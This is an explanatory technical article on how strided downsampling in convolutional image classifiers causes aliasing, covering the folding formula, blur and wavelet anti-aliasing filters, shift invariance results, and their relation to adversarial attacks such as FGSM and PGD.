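# Aliasing in Network Downsampling as a Source of Adversarial Vulnerability

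## How downsampling folds high frequencies into low ones

A convolutional neural network is a kind of program that recognises images using a series of layers. Each layer slides small grids of learned numbers, called filters, over its input and produces a stack of two-dimensional arrays, called feature maps, one per channel. The maps get smaller deeper in the network. A photograph of 224 by 224 pixels typically ends as maps of 7 by 7, after five halvings of height and width. This downsampling saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. Most networks do it crudely, by keeping only every second value in each direction.

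When downsampling discards samples, fine detail that the smaller array cannot represent reappears as coarse structure that was not in the original. Engineers call this aliasing. The rule in signal processing is to prevent it by applying a low-pass filter, which removes or weakens rapid variations, before discarding samples. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, uses the familiar example of wheels that seem to spin backwards in films because the camera takes too few frames per second.

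An attacker who can change each pixel by a few grey levels, too little for a person to notice, can usually make the same networks misidentify the object. Since 2021, several research groups have argued that aliasing helps these attacks succeed, and have built networks that limit aliasing when they downsample, hoping to make them harder to attack. Others doubt that aliasing is the main weakness.

### Waves and samples

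Take a row of $N$ numbers, say the brightness along one line of pixels. Any such row is also a sum of waves, and the discrete Fourier transform is the recipe for finding them. For each whole number $k$ from 0 to $N-1$ it yields one complex number,

$$X[k]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N},$$

whose magnitude gives the strength of the wave that completes $k$ cycles over the row, and whose angle gives the point in its cycle at which that wave starts. The transform loses nothing, since the waves add up to the original row again. $X[0]$ is the sum of all the values, so it carries the average brightness. The fastest wave that $N$ samples can hold flips sign at every step and has $N/2$ cycles. For ordinary real-valued signals the indices above $N/2$ hold mirror images of those below, so a cosine with $k$ cycles and amplitude $A$ (with $k$ strictly between 0 and $N/2$) puts $AN/2$ into $X[k]$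 and the same into $X[N-k]$. An image has waves in two directions, and the transform runs along rows and columns alike.

The sampling theorem gives the rate at which a continuous signal must be sampled. In the version that Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba (2022) use in *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks*, $s$ samples per period represent a periodic signal uniquely if and only if it contains no wave of frequency $s/2$ or above. Half the sampling rate is called the Nyquist frequency, after Harry Nyquist, whose 1928 paper often gets the credit for the theorem. Claude Shannon revived the theorem after the Second World War. In older literature, "Nyquist rate" can mean either the sampling rate or half of it, as Smith (2007) warns in *Sampling Theory*. The theorem excludes waves at exactly the Nyquist frequency because their samples depend on where the wave starts. The samples may fall on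 crest and trough in turn, but if the wave starts a quarter of a cycle later, they are all zero and show no wave.

Keeping every second sample halves the sampling rate and therefore the Nyquist frequency. Eight samples can represent a wave of up to four cycles, but four samples can represent only up to two. A wave of three cycles across the original eight samples therefore becomes a wave of one cycle across the remaining four.

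### The folding formula

What it turns into follows from a few lines of algebra. Let $y[m]=x[2m]$ be the row after stride 2 (the stride is the step between the positions that survive), and let $Y$ be its transform. Add two entries of the original transform that lie half the spectrum apart. Moving the index by $N/2$ multiplies the $n$-th term of the sum by $e^{-\pi i n}$, which is $+1$ for even $n$ and $-1$ for odd $n$. Therefore

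$$X[k]+X[k+N/2]=\sum_{n=0}^{N-1}x[n]\,\bigl(1+(-1)^n\bigr)\,e^{-2\pi i kn/N}.$$

The bracket equals 2 at even positions and 0 at odd ones, so only the terms with $n=2m$ remain, and these are exactly the samples that the stride keeps:

$$X[k]+X[k+N/2]=2\sum_{m=0}^{N/2-1}x[2m]\,e^{-2\pi i km/(N/2)}=2\,Y[k].$$

Dividing by two gives the folding formula:

$$Y[k]=\frac{X[k]+X[k+N/2]}{2}.$$

Keeping every second sample of a signal splits its spectrum into two halves and averages them. *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)* (Smith, 2007) proves more generally that keeping every $L$-th sample splits the spectrum into $L$ pieces, adds them and divides by $L$. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2021) gives the two-dimensional version for images. With stride 2 in both directions, the large spectrum is divided into four blocks, and the small spectrum is their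 mean. Each entry of the small spectrum is therefore an average of four numbers, only one of which belongs at that frequency.

Eight samples are enough to see it happen. Let

$$x[n]=\cos(2\pi n/8)+0.5\cos(2\pi\cdot 3n/8),$$

a slow wave of amplitude 1 with a fast one of amplitude 0.5 on top.

| $n$ | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| slow wave | 1 | 0.71 | 0 | −0.71 | −1 | −0.71 | 0 | 0.71 |
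| fast wave | 0.5 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 | −0.5 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 |
| sum $x[n]$ | 1.5 | 0.35 | 0 | −0.35 | −1.5 | −0.35 | 0 | 0.35 |

Stride 2 keeps positions 0, 2, 4 and 6, whose values are 1.5, 0, −1.5 and 0. These values form a single wave of amplitude 1.5, because the fast wave equals half the slow one at every kept position. The formula gives the same amplitude. Since $X[1]=X[7]=4$ and $X[3]=X[5]=2$, $Y[1]=(4+2)/2=3$. A cosine of amplitude $A$ on four samples has $Y[1]=2A$, so $A=1.5$. Removing the fast wave with a low-pass filter before downsampling would have left 1, 0, −1, 0.

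It is impossible to tell from the four remaining numbers that a third of the wave's amplitude came from the fast wave. If the fast wave had the opposite sign, the amplitude would be 0.5. If it were also as strong as the slow wave, the two would cancel and the slow wave would disappear from the output. Moving the original signal by one position also reduces the amplitude from 1.5 to 0.5, because the stride then keeps 0.35, −0.35, −0.35, 0.35. This sensitivity to small shifts first drew attention to aliasing in these networks in 2018.

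The extreme case is a row that alternates between $+8/255$ and $-8/255$. (Images store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and networks usually receive it divided by 255, so this is a change of eight levels up or down.) The row's average is zero, and its only wave is the fastest one, at $k=N/2$, which the formula maps to $Y[0]$, the average of the downsampled row. Every sample that downsampling keeps equals $+8/255$, so the fine ripple becomes a uniform shift in brightness.

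### Where networks downsample

Networks usually downsample with strided convolutions. To save time, a stride-2 convolution applies its filter only at every second position along each axis, which gives the same result as applying the filter everywhere and then discarding three of every four values. The folding formula therefore applies to the map that the filter would have produced at full resolution.

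Max pooling takes the largest value in each small window. Zhang likewise splits it into a maximum evaluated at every position and a stride that discards some of the results. The maximum is not a low-pass filter, and because it is non-linear, it can create high frequencies that its input did not have. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba therefore count both the maximum and the stride as sources of aliasing.

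Average pooling takes the mean of each window instead, which is equivalent to blurring the signal with a box filter and then discarding samples. The blur is a weak low-pass filter. For eight samples and windows of two, it keeps 92% of the amplitude of a one-cycle wave, 38% of a three-cycle wave, and none of the alternating pattern. Early convolutional networks used average pooling, but max pooling displaced it because it gave better accuracy on the tasks of the time.

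Residual networks (ResNets) also downsample in their skip connections, which are easy to overlook. A skip connection adds the input of a block of layers to the block's output. When the block halves the resolution of its feature maps, the skip connection must do the same to its copy of the input, usually with a strided convolution whose filter covers a single pixel. This filter can mix channels but not combine neighbouring positions, so it cannot smooth the feature maps before the stride. Ribeiro and Schön include these connections when they look for aliasing in a ResNet, along with the strided convolutions and max pooling.

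Architectures differ in which downsampling layers they use. In Zhang's count, VGG has five max-pooling layers and no other downsampling, MobileNetV2 has five strided convolutions, and DenseNet has one strided convolution, one max pooling and three average poolings. ResNet, which much of the robustness work uses, has four strided convolutions and one max pooling, not counting those in its skip connections. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba identify the ReLU as another possible source of aliasing. It sets negative values to zero after most convolutions, and its sharp corner generates new high frequencies.

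### Attacks, budgets and defences

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered slightly so that a classifier changes its answer. Croce and Hein (2020) define it formally in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. If the network correctly classifies an image $x$ as class $c$, then $z$ is adversarial if it is a valid image, lies within distance $\epsilon$ of $x$, and receives a class other than $c$. The number $\epsilon$ is the attacker's perturbation budget. An $L_\infty$ budget limits the change to each value, $\max_i|z_i-x_i|\le\epsilon$. An $L_2$ budget limits the total change, $\sqrt{\sum_i(z_i-x_i)^2}\le\epsilon$, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread over many. On CIFAR-10, a widely used set of 32-by-32 colour images in ten classes, the usual budgets are $8/255$ for $L_\infty$ and 0.5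 for $L_2$. An $L_2$ change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of such an image, alters each value by about $2.3/255$.

To find a harmful change, an attacker who knows the network computes the gradient of its loss $L$ (the measure of error that training minimises) with respect to the image rather than the weights $\theta$. The Fast Gradient Sign Method, or FGSM, which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced, moves every value by the full budget in whichever direction raises the loss:

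$$x'=x+\epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\bigr),$$

where $y$ is the correct label. One gradient computation suffices. Projected Gradient Descent, or PGD, takes many smaller steps of size $\alpha$:

$$x^{t+1}=\Pi\Bigl(x^t+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x L(\theta,x^t,y)\bigr)\Bigr).$$

After each step, the projection $\Pi$ brings the image back inside the budget, which for $L_\infty$ means clipping the perturbation. Attackers often start from a random point within the budget and repeat the whole search several times. "PGD-10" means PGD with ten steps. For $L_2$ budgets, the step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

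Gradient masking occurs when a network's gradients are zero or misleading, so that PGD stalls even though adversarial examples exist. Croce and Hein describe a published CIFAR-10 defence against which PGD achieved little, because the network was so confident that almost every entry of the gradient came out as zero in finite-precision arithmetic. Dividing the network's outputs by a constant made the attack far more effective without changing any of the network's decisions. Their remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed ensemble of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of APGD, a form of PGD that halves its step size when progress stalls, and one of these uses a loss that does not depend on the scale of the outputs. The third, FAB, searches for the nearest point at which the class changes, and the fourth, Square Attack, works by trial and error without gradients. Croce and Hein tested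 AutoAttack on more than 50 published models. For all but two, it found lower robust accuracy (accuracy on attacked images) than the original papers had reported, and for 13 the drop exceeded ten percentage points. They present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences, not as the strongest possible attack.

The most dependable defence is adversarial training, which puts attacked images into the training itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, cast it as a problem with two nested parts:

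$$\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{\delta\in S}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Bigr].$$

The inner part searches for the worst change $\delta$ in the permitted set $S$, and the outer part adjusts the weights to reduce the loss from that change. With PGD as the inner attack, each training step takes several times as much computation as usual, because every attack step needs its own gradient. Native robustness is the robustness a network has without any such training.

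Using FGSM for the inner part takes far less computation, but it sometimes fails badly. Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*, trained a CIFAR-10 network against plain FGSM at $8/255$ and got 85.18% clean accuracy and 0.00% under PGD. With a random starting point for the FGSM step, accuracy under PGD rose to 44.01%. They named the failure catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks collapses during FGSM training while accuracy against FGSM stays high. Pan (2026), in *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, recorded a fall from 45% to 0.5% under PGD-10 within a single epoch, or one pass through the training data.

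### What an attacker could do with the folding

Adversarial perturbations often look like faint noise, which is full of high frequencies. If a stride folds those frequencies into low ones, a change that no person would notice in the image can become a broad change in a feature map. *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* (Grabinski, Jung and colleagues, 2022) warns that the network then responds to local, uncorrelated pixel changes as if they were a global manipulation of the image. Rodríguez-Muñoz and Torralba hypothesize that attacks work in part by exploiting aliasing. Their toy system computes the horizontal gradient of an image with a strided convolution. An attacker who knows the stride concentrates on the pixels in even rows and columns, which survive downsampling, and uses the others to hide the change. At a budget of $16/255$, the output changes drastically while the picture looks the same.

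Suppose an attacker wants to raise every value of a map by $c$ after a bare stride of 2. The attacker can add $c$ to every pixel of the original map, or only to the quarter of the pixels that survive the stride. Both changes produce the same small map, but the second has half the $L_2$ norm. Their $L_\infty$ norms are equal, but the second change leaves the other three quarters of the pixels free for other uses. In frequency terms, the second change is the sum of a uniform shift of $c/4$ and three alternating patterns of the same strength (along the rows, along the columns, and a checkerboard). The stride folds all four into a uniform shift of $c$.

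Real networks convolve before they discard samples, and the filter can make aliasing worse or better. A one-dimensional filter with weights $-\tfrac12, 1, -\tfrac12$, a simple detector of fine lines, does not respond to uniform brightening because its weights sum to zero. But it doubles the alternating pattern of $\pm 8/255$, which the stride then turns into a uniform shift of $16/255$, so an attacker can still get a constant output from this filter. A filter with weights $\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac14$ instead cancels the alternating pattern to exactly zero before the stride, leaving nothing to fold into low frequencies.

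Aliasing cannot fully explain adversarial examples. Goodfellow and colleagues showed that a linear classifier is vulnerable because it has many inputs: changing each of $n$ inputs by $\epsilon$, with signs that match the weights, moves the output by $\epsilon m n$, where $m$ is the average size of a weight. On MNIST, FGSM with a perturbation of 0.25 drove the error rate of a single-layer classifier, which has no stride or pooling, to 99.9%. It is still unclear how much poor sampling adds to this weakness in convolutional networks.

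The two filters above also show why an architecture diagram cannot settle that question. A stride without a fixed blur in front of it permits aliasing but does not force it, since training could turn the convolution before the stride into a low-pass filter. Ribeiro and Schön make this point and another about channels. Within one channel, $X[k]+X[k+N/2]$ is a single sum of two unknowns, which cannot be recovered from that sum alone. A second channel that filters the same input differently gives a different sum of the two, and later layers might in principle combine the sums to recover both unknowns. A network may therefore alias heavily in each channel and still lose little information overall. Only measurement in trained networks can show how much folding occurs and whether it grows under attack. Ribeiro and Schön were among the first to attempt this, in 2021, and their results led them to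 doubt that aliasing is the main weakness that attacks exploit.

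## 2018 to 2019: one-pixel shifts and a blur before downsampling

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so a convolutional network should recognise a dog just as well when the dog is one pixel further left. Azulay and Weiss (2018) showed in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* that widely used networks often fail to do this, and attributed the failure to downsampling that ignores the sampling theorem.

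### How often one pixel changes the answer

The first experiment used 200 random photographs from ImageNet, a benchmark with 1,000 object classes. Azulay and Weiss placed each photograph in a larger frame, filled the rest by simple inpainting, and moved the photograph vertically one pixel at a time. VGG16, ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 classified the result at every position. For about 28% of the images, a one-pixel step moved the correct class into or out of a network's top five predictions. The two newer networks were less stable than VGG16, although they were more accurate.

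Inpainted borders look odd, which might have caused the changed predictions. Azulay and Weiss therefore repeated the test by sliding a cropping window over the original photograph, always keeping the object inside the window. Many predictions still changed. The rate depends a good deal on the set-up. In a later version of the paper, a one-pixel shift or rescaling changed the top prediction about 10% of the time when the embedded photograph was close to 220 pixels wide, roughly the standard input size for VGG16 and ResNet-50. At widths near 100 pixels, where the images look unlike the training data, the newer networks' top prediction changed about 30% of the time.

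### Why a stride breaks shift invariance

After a layer with stride 2, the feature map shifts with the image only if the image shifts by a multiple of 2 pixels. Each further stride-2 layer doubles that multiple. Azulay and Weiss put the total downsampling factor of InceptionResNetV2 at 45, so exact invariance holds for only one in $45^2=2{,}025$ possible shifts.

A weaker property, shiftability, would be enough. Azulay and Weiss borrow the term from older work on image transforms and call a map shiftable if its discarded values can be interpolated from the kept ones. By the sampling theorem, this holds only if the map contains no frequencies too high for the smaller grid to represent. Azulay and Weiss prove that the sum of the kept values in a shiftable map stays the same when the image moves. ResNet-50 and InceptionResNetV2 end with global pooling, which reduces each final map to a single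 average for the classifier, so those averages would not change if every map were shiftable.

For a single stride of 2, the folding formula gives the sum of the kept samples as $Y[0]=(X[0]+X[N/2])/2$. Moving the signal by one position leaves $X[0]$ unchanged but reverses the sign of $X[N/2]$, the entry for the alternating pattern, so the sum changes by exactly the size of $X[N/2]$. To test whether this happens in trained networks, Azulay and Weiss counted how often the sum of a randomly chosen map changed by more than 20% of its mean as the input moved. In the two newer networks, the count rose towards the deeper layers.

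Training with random crops could have taught the networks to ignore shifts. Azulay and Weiss think the networks learned this only for images framed the way photographers frame them, with a large, centered subject. In more than 900 of the 1,000 ImageNet classes, object positions and sizes were far from uniform. Among 1,000 test images, one-pixel shifts almost never changed the prediction for those that closely resembled training images, but the chance of a change approached 30% for the least typical ones.

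The clearest evidence that subsampling breaks shift invariance comes from a small experiment on CIFAR-10. Azulay and Weiss trained two fairly shallow networks in the style of AlexNet, one with subsampling and one without. Both reached about 80% accuracy, and the one without subsampling was perfectly invariant to shifts. However, keeping full resolution takes too much computation for larger images. Signal processing offers an alternative, blurring before subsampling, but Azulay and Weiss feared this might lower accuracy.

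### A blur between the maximum and the stride

In 2019, Zhang found that blurring before downsampling need not reduce accuracy if the blur is placed correctly. Earlier work had treated blurred downsampling and max pooling as alternatives. Max pooling is equivalent to taking a dense maximum and then subsampling, so Zhang could combine the two methods by putting a blur between those steps.

Zhang's example is the row 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1, which wraps around at its ends. Max pooling over pairs gives 0, 1, 0, 1, but if the row shifts by one position, it gives 1, 1, 1, 1. Both outputs are samples of the same dense row of maxima, 0, 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 1. Counting from zero, the first takes the even positions and the second takes the odd ones. Zhang replaces each value of the dense row with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights $\tfrac14,\tfrac12,\tfrac14$, and then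 discards every second value. The two outputs become 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 and 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75.

The sums were 2 and 4 without the blur, and both are 3 with it, because its weights cancel the alternating pattern. The remaining difference comes from a wave of two cycles across the eight positions, which is exactly the Nyquist frequency of the shorter row. The blur halves the wave's amplitude but does not remove it.

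Zhang calls the combined blur and subsampling BlurPool, and the version that takes a dense maximum first MaxBlurPool. For a strided convolution, the network evaluates the convolution at every position, applies the ReLU, and then applies BlurPool, so the blur also smooths the sharp corners that the ReLU creates. In average pooling, BlurPool replaces the box blur with a stronger one.

Blurring before downsampling brings back the computation that the stride used to save. The first strided convolution in ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNetV2 works on the full-size image, where this extra computation is greatest, and Zhang left it unblurred. The layer closest to the pixels an attacker would change can therefore still alias in these networks.

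### What the small blur removes and what it leaves

Zhang's ImageNet experiments use three filters, each scaled so that its weights sum to one. Rect-2 has weights proportional to [1, 1] and is the blur inside average pooling. Tri-3 has [1, 2, 1], and Bin-5 has [1, 4, 6, 4, 1]. Each filter runs along rows and then along columns, so Tri-3 gives the centre pixel a weight of $4/16$, its direct neighbours $2/16$ and the corners $1/16$.

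To find how Tri-3 treats a wave, feed it $e^{iwn}$, where $w=2\pi k/N$ is the angle by which a wave of $k$ cycles advances per sample. The output at position $n$ is

$$\tfrac14e^{iw(n-1)}+\tfrac12e^{iwn}+\tfrac14e^{iw(n+1)}=e^{iwn}\Bigl(\tfrac12+\tfrac12\cos w\Bigr)=e^{iwn}\cos^2(w/2).$$

The wave keeps its frequency and position, and its amplitude shrinks by the factor $\cos^2(w/2)$. *Blur Filters*, a textbook chapter on MIT's computer vision site, gives the same result as $2+2\cos(2\pi u/N)$ for the unscaled weights 1, 2, 1. The factor falls steadily from 1 for a constant signal to 0 for the alternating pattern. A plain average of three neighbours is worse behaved, because it leaves a third of the alternating pattern's amplitude and reverses its sign. Bin-5 is Tri-3 applied twice, so its factor is $\cos^4(w/2)$. For a row of eight samples, these are the shares of a wave's amplitude that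 survive:

| Cycles across eight samples | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rect-2 | 1 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 |
| Tri-3 | 1 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| Bin-5 | 1 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |

In the earlier eight-sample example, a bare stride gave a wave of amplitude 1.5 instead of 1. With Tri-3 in front of the stride, the slow wave falls from 1 to 0.854 and the fast one from 0.5 to 0.073, so the output has amplitude 0.93. The filter removes 85% of the false component, but it also removes 15% of the slow wave, which the smaller row could have represented.

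Without a blur, moving the signal by one position changed the amplitude from 1.5 to 0.5. With Tri-3, it changes from 0.93 to 0.78, and with Bin-5 from 0.74 to 0.72. The longer filter almost removes the dependence on position, but it also removes a quarter of the wanted signal. With any short filter, reducing this dependence further means losing more of the wanted signal. Grabinski and colleagues note that such blurs reduce aliasing but cannot entirely remove it, partly because the filters are so small.

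Filter length also affects where the output samples lie. Keeping only the even positions in a row of 128 pixels shifts the centre of the samples by half a pixel. A filter with an even number of weights can correct this shift because its centre lies between two pixels. For this reason, the notes to the code package hosted by Adobe, Zhang's employer, give 4 as the correct filter length for halving even-sized maps.

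### Consistency, accuracy and corrupted images

Zhang's main measure is shift consistency, the probability that a network gives two randomly shifted copies of an image the same label:

$$\mathrm{consistency}=\Pr\bigl[\hat y(\mathrm{shift}_a(x))=\hat y(\mathrm{shift}_b(x))\bigr],$$

where $\hat y$ is the predicted class and $a$ and $b$ are random shifts. A network can be consistently wrong, so the measure needs accuracy beside it. On ImageNet, Zhang shifted the crop within a larger image, as a small camera movement would. His results with the Bin-5 filter, in percent, include these:

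| Network | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, Bin-5 | Consistency, original | Consistency, Bin-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.55 | 56.58 | 78.18 | 82.51 |
| VGG16 | 71.59 | 72.33 | 88.52 | 90.19 |
| ResNet-18 | 69.74 | 71.38 | 85.11 | 88.25 |
| ResNet-50 | 76.16 | 77.04 | 89.20 | 91.31 |
| DenseNet-121 | 74.43 | 75.03 | 88.81 | 90.39 |
| MobileNetV2 | 71.88 | 72.50 | 86.50 | 87.79 |

For comparison, going from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, raised consistency by only 0.6 points and accuracy by 1.2. Accuracy rose with all three filters in all nine networks that Zhang tried. This surprised him, since a blur throws information away, and he suggests that it acts as a regulariser, a constraint that helps a network generalise. Most of the accuracy gains are below one point, and he downloaded the original networks already trained instead of retraining them, so any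 single gain could be partly luck. Luck is a less likely explanation for all 27 comparisons going the same way.

The blurred ResNet-50 was also more accurate on corrupted images. ImageNet-C contains 15 kinds of corruption, such as noise, fog and JPEG compression. With Bin-5, the average error fell from 60.6% to 58.1%. It fell from 68.7% to 64.3% under Gaussian noise, which is rich in high frequencies, but did not improve under motion blur. ImageNet-P consists of short clips in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. The predicted class changed between frames less often, with the rate falling from 7.9% to 6.9% on average and from 4.9% to 3.8% for translations. Unlike an attacker's changes, these corruptions are random, or at least do not depend on the network.

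On CIFAR-10, Zhang tested whether training on shifted images makes the blur unnecessary. Training on them raised the consistency of a VGG network without any blur from 88.1% to 96.6%. A seven-weight filter reached 98.1% without shifted training images and 98.8% with them. When he let training adjust the blur weights, starting from the fixed ones, accuracy held but the five-weight filter's consistency dropped from 98.4% to 97.3%. In principle a network can learn its own low-pass filters, but here the training objective did little to encourage this and even weakened the filters Zhang had supplied.

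### What survived the blur

Azulay and Weiss tested Zhang's networks with their own protocols and called anti-aliasing "only a partial solution". When the embedded photograph had an unfamiliar size, a one-pixel shift still changed the prediction about 15% of the time. For atypical images under the cropping protocol, the rate reached 20%.

Azulay and Weiss explain that the sampling argument covers linear systems, and networks are not linear. Suppose one row has a single 1 among zeros, and a copy has the 1 moved by one position. Blurring both with the unscaled weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keeping every second value gives 0, 4, 4, 0 and 1, 6, 1, 0. Both rows sum to 8, as the sampling argument predicts. But if a ReLU follows with a bias that lets only values above 5 through, the first row becomes all zeros while the second stays positive at its peak, so the sums differ. Azulay and Weiss show that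 the same can happen even after an ideal low-pass filter. Whether a blurred network is shift-invariant therefore depends on its learned weights and biases, and no blur before the stride can guarantee it.

Larger models trained on far more data can still be sensitive to one-pixel shifts. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) tested two such models, DINOv2 and OpenCLIP. They used each model's internal representation of an image to retrieve the most similar picture among 1,300 of the same class. For about 40% of test images, some one-pixel shift changed which picture was retrieved.

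### Shifts as attacks, and the attacks Zhang did not run

The 40% figure is for an adversary who picks the worst shift. Zhang's consistency is an average over random shifts, and the two can differ widely. For a standard ResNet-50, Shifman and Weiss found that the predicted class stayed the same under a random one-pixel shift 94.5% of the time, but did so under every one-pixel shift for only 86.5% of images.

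*Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness* (Engstrom, Tran and colleagues, 2017) had already treated shifts as attacks, without reference to sampling. Its adversary could rotate an image by up to 30 degrees and shift it by about 10% of its width. A grid search over these changes cut the accuracy of a standard CIFAR-10 network from 93% to 3%, and that of an ImageNet network from 76% to 31%. Robustness to rotations and shifts was largely unrelated to robustness to small pixel changes, and adversarial training with PGD did not protect networks against rotations and shifts. A filter that makes a network more robust to shifts may therefore do little against FGSM or PGD.

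Zhang tested one adversary, on CIFAR-10 with a 13-layer VGG network. The adversary could shift each image by up to a set number of pixels, and an image counted as correct only if the network classified it correctly at every permitted position. There were 25 positions for a limit of two pixels, and all 1,024 for a limit of sixteen. Networks with longer blur filters were more accurate under this test, and one with the seven-weight filter, trained without shifted images, was more accurate than an unblurred network trained with them.

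This adversary cannot change pixel values. An adversary with an $L_\infty$ budget can, which gives it more ways to attack. In the eight-sample setting, Tri-3 reduces a three-cycle ripple of amplitude $8/255$ to a false slow wave of about $1.2/255$, but a one-cycle ripple of the same size passes through at about $6.8/255$ without aliasing. The blur also does not limit how strongly the convolution before it amplifies either ripple. Zhang ran no FGSM, PGD or other pixel attack, and he listed robustness to adversarial examples as future work. When Grabinski and colleagues combined BlurPool with FGSM training in 2022, their smaller CIFAR-10 network had 0.06% accuracy under AutoAttack.

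## 2020 to 2021: better filters, exact shift invariance, and its cost in adversarial robustness

Zhang's blur reduced aliasing in networks and made their predictions more stable under shifts. Work from 2020 and 2021 showed that these are separate effects. Some groups designed or placed filters more carefully, one made networks exactly shift-invariant even though they still aliased, and another showed that shift invariance can itself make a network easier to attack.

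### Blurring where the detail is

A fixed blur treats every part of a feature map alike. Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020), in *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, give the example of an image with speckle noise in the background and softer edges in the foreground. A blur strong enough for the speckle smears the edges. Their layer therefore computes its filters from the feature map itself. A small convolutional block outputs a separate 3-by-3 filter $w$ for every position $(i,j)$ and for each of eight groups of channels $g$, and the layer applies it before the stride:

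$$Y^{g}_{i,j}=\sum_{p,q}w^{p,q}_{i,j,g}\,X_{i+p,\,j+q}.$$

A softmax makes the nine weights positive and sum to one, so the filter leaves a constant signal unchanged and cannot amplify any wave. Zou and colleagues say this ensures a low-pass filter, but such weights need not weaken high-frequency waves. A filter with weights $\tfrac12,0,\tfrac12$ passes the alternating pattern at full strength with its sign reversed, and a filter with nearly all its weight in the centre does almost nothing. How much the layer blurs therefore depends on training. In the trained networks, it blurred more around busy texture and sharp contours and less in smooth backgrounds.

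On ImageNet, a plain ResNet-101 reached 77.7% accuracy, compared with 78.4% with a fixed 3-by-3 blur and 79.0% with the adaptive layer. With 5-by-5 filters, the fixed blur gained nothing over the plain network, while the adaptive one reached 78.6%. Shift consistency was 90.6% without a blur, 91.6% with the fixed 3-by-3 filter and 91.8% with the adaptive one, so adapting the filter mostly recovered accuracy that a uniform blur loses. The layer also adds trainable parameters, which may account for some of the gain.

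### Wavelet pooling

Li, Shen and colleagues (2020), in *Wavelet Integrated CNNs for Noise-Robust Image Classification*, replaced every downsampling step with a discrete wavelet transform. In one dimension the transform runs a low-pass filter $l$ and a high-pass filter $h$ over a row and keeps every second output of each:

$$x^{\text{low}}_k=\sum_j l_{j-2k}\,x_j,\qquad x^{\text{high}}_k=\sum_j h_{j-2k}\,x_j.$$

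An inverse transform can rebuild the original from the two half-length rows. The forward transform splits an image into four small maps, one of low frequencies and three of horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail. The networks, called WaveCNets, pass on only the low-frequency map.

The longer journal version, *WaveCNet* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2021), contrasts these filters, which come from wavelet theory, with Zhang's, which it calls ad hoc, but the two sets overlap. The simplest wavelet, Haar, has the low-pass weights $1/\sqrt2,\,1/\sqrt2$, so in two dimensions its low-frequency map is average pooling with every value doubled. The wavelet that did best on ResNet-18 has the weights 0.354, 0.707 and 0.354, which are Zhang's Tri-3 weights multiplied by $\sqrt2$, so it lets through the same share of each wave as Tri-3 and produces the same aliasing.

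The accuracies are consistent with this. ResNet-18's accuracy rose from 69.76% to 71.62% with the best wavelet and to 71.47% with Haar, close to the 71.38% that Zhang had reported for Bin-5. Longer filters from the Daubechies family, which separate low from high frequencies more sharply but are not symmetric, did worse, and the longest lowered ResNet-18's accuracy to 68.74%.

Li and colleagues mainly targeted noise. They averaged the error under three kinds of noise from ImageNet-C, on a scale where AlexNet scores 100, and wavelet pooling lowered it from 88.97 to 80.38 for ResNet-18. Even the long Daubechies filters that reduced clean accuracy lowered the noise error for the smaller ResNets, but VGG16 hardly benefited from any wavelet. Li and colleagues also report better robustness under six adversarial attacks. In 2022, Grabinski and colleagues evaluated both wavelet pooling and adaptive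 blurring under FGSM training, a harder test.

### Where a blur helps and where it hurts

Blurring every downsampling layer may be unnecessary, since some layers could learn a blur themselves. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) identified which layers cannot. For each stride, they trace back to the last operation that can create high frequencies, usually a ReLU, or to the last skip connection if that is nearer. Any learned blur must come from the filters between that point and the stride. In a ResNet, the strided skip connections have only one-pixel filters there, which cannot learn to be low-pass filters, while the first convolution has 7-by-7 filters, which are large enough to learn a blur.

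Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory by adding a fixed 3-by-3 low-pass filter at one kind of place at a time in ResNet-50. The accuracies on ImageNet are averages over three training runs:

| Where the filter goes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 76.49 |
| Strided skip connections | 77.15 |
| Main path of the strided blocks | 76.88 |
| Max pooling | 76.56 |
| First convolution | 76.10 |
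| Every convolution | 73.91 |

Filtering the skip connections improved accuracy most, as predicted, while filtering the first convolution reduced it. Filtering everywhere reduced accuracy substantially, to about 61% with larger filters on both sides of each convolution. The best network had filters at every strided layer except the first convolution and reached 77.47% accuracy.

A blur also widens the area of the image that affects later filters, which could explain the gain even if aliasing played no part. Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this with a variant that widens the area further by moving the blur and the stride ahead of the trainable convolution. With 3-by-3 filters, the variant did worse than the ordinary placement at all four places where they tried it.

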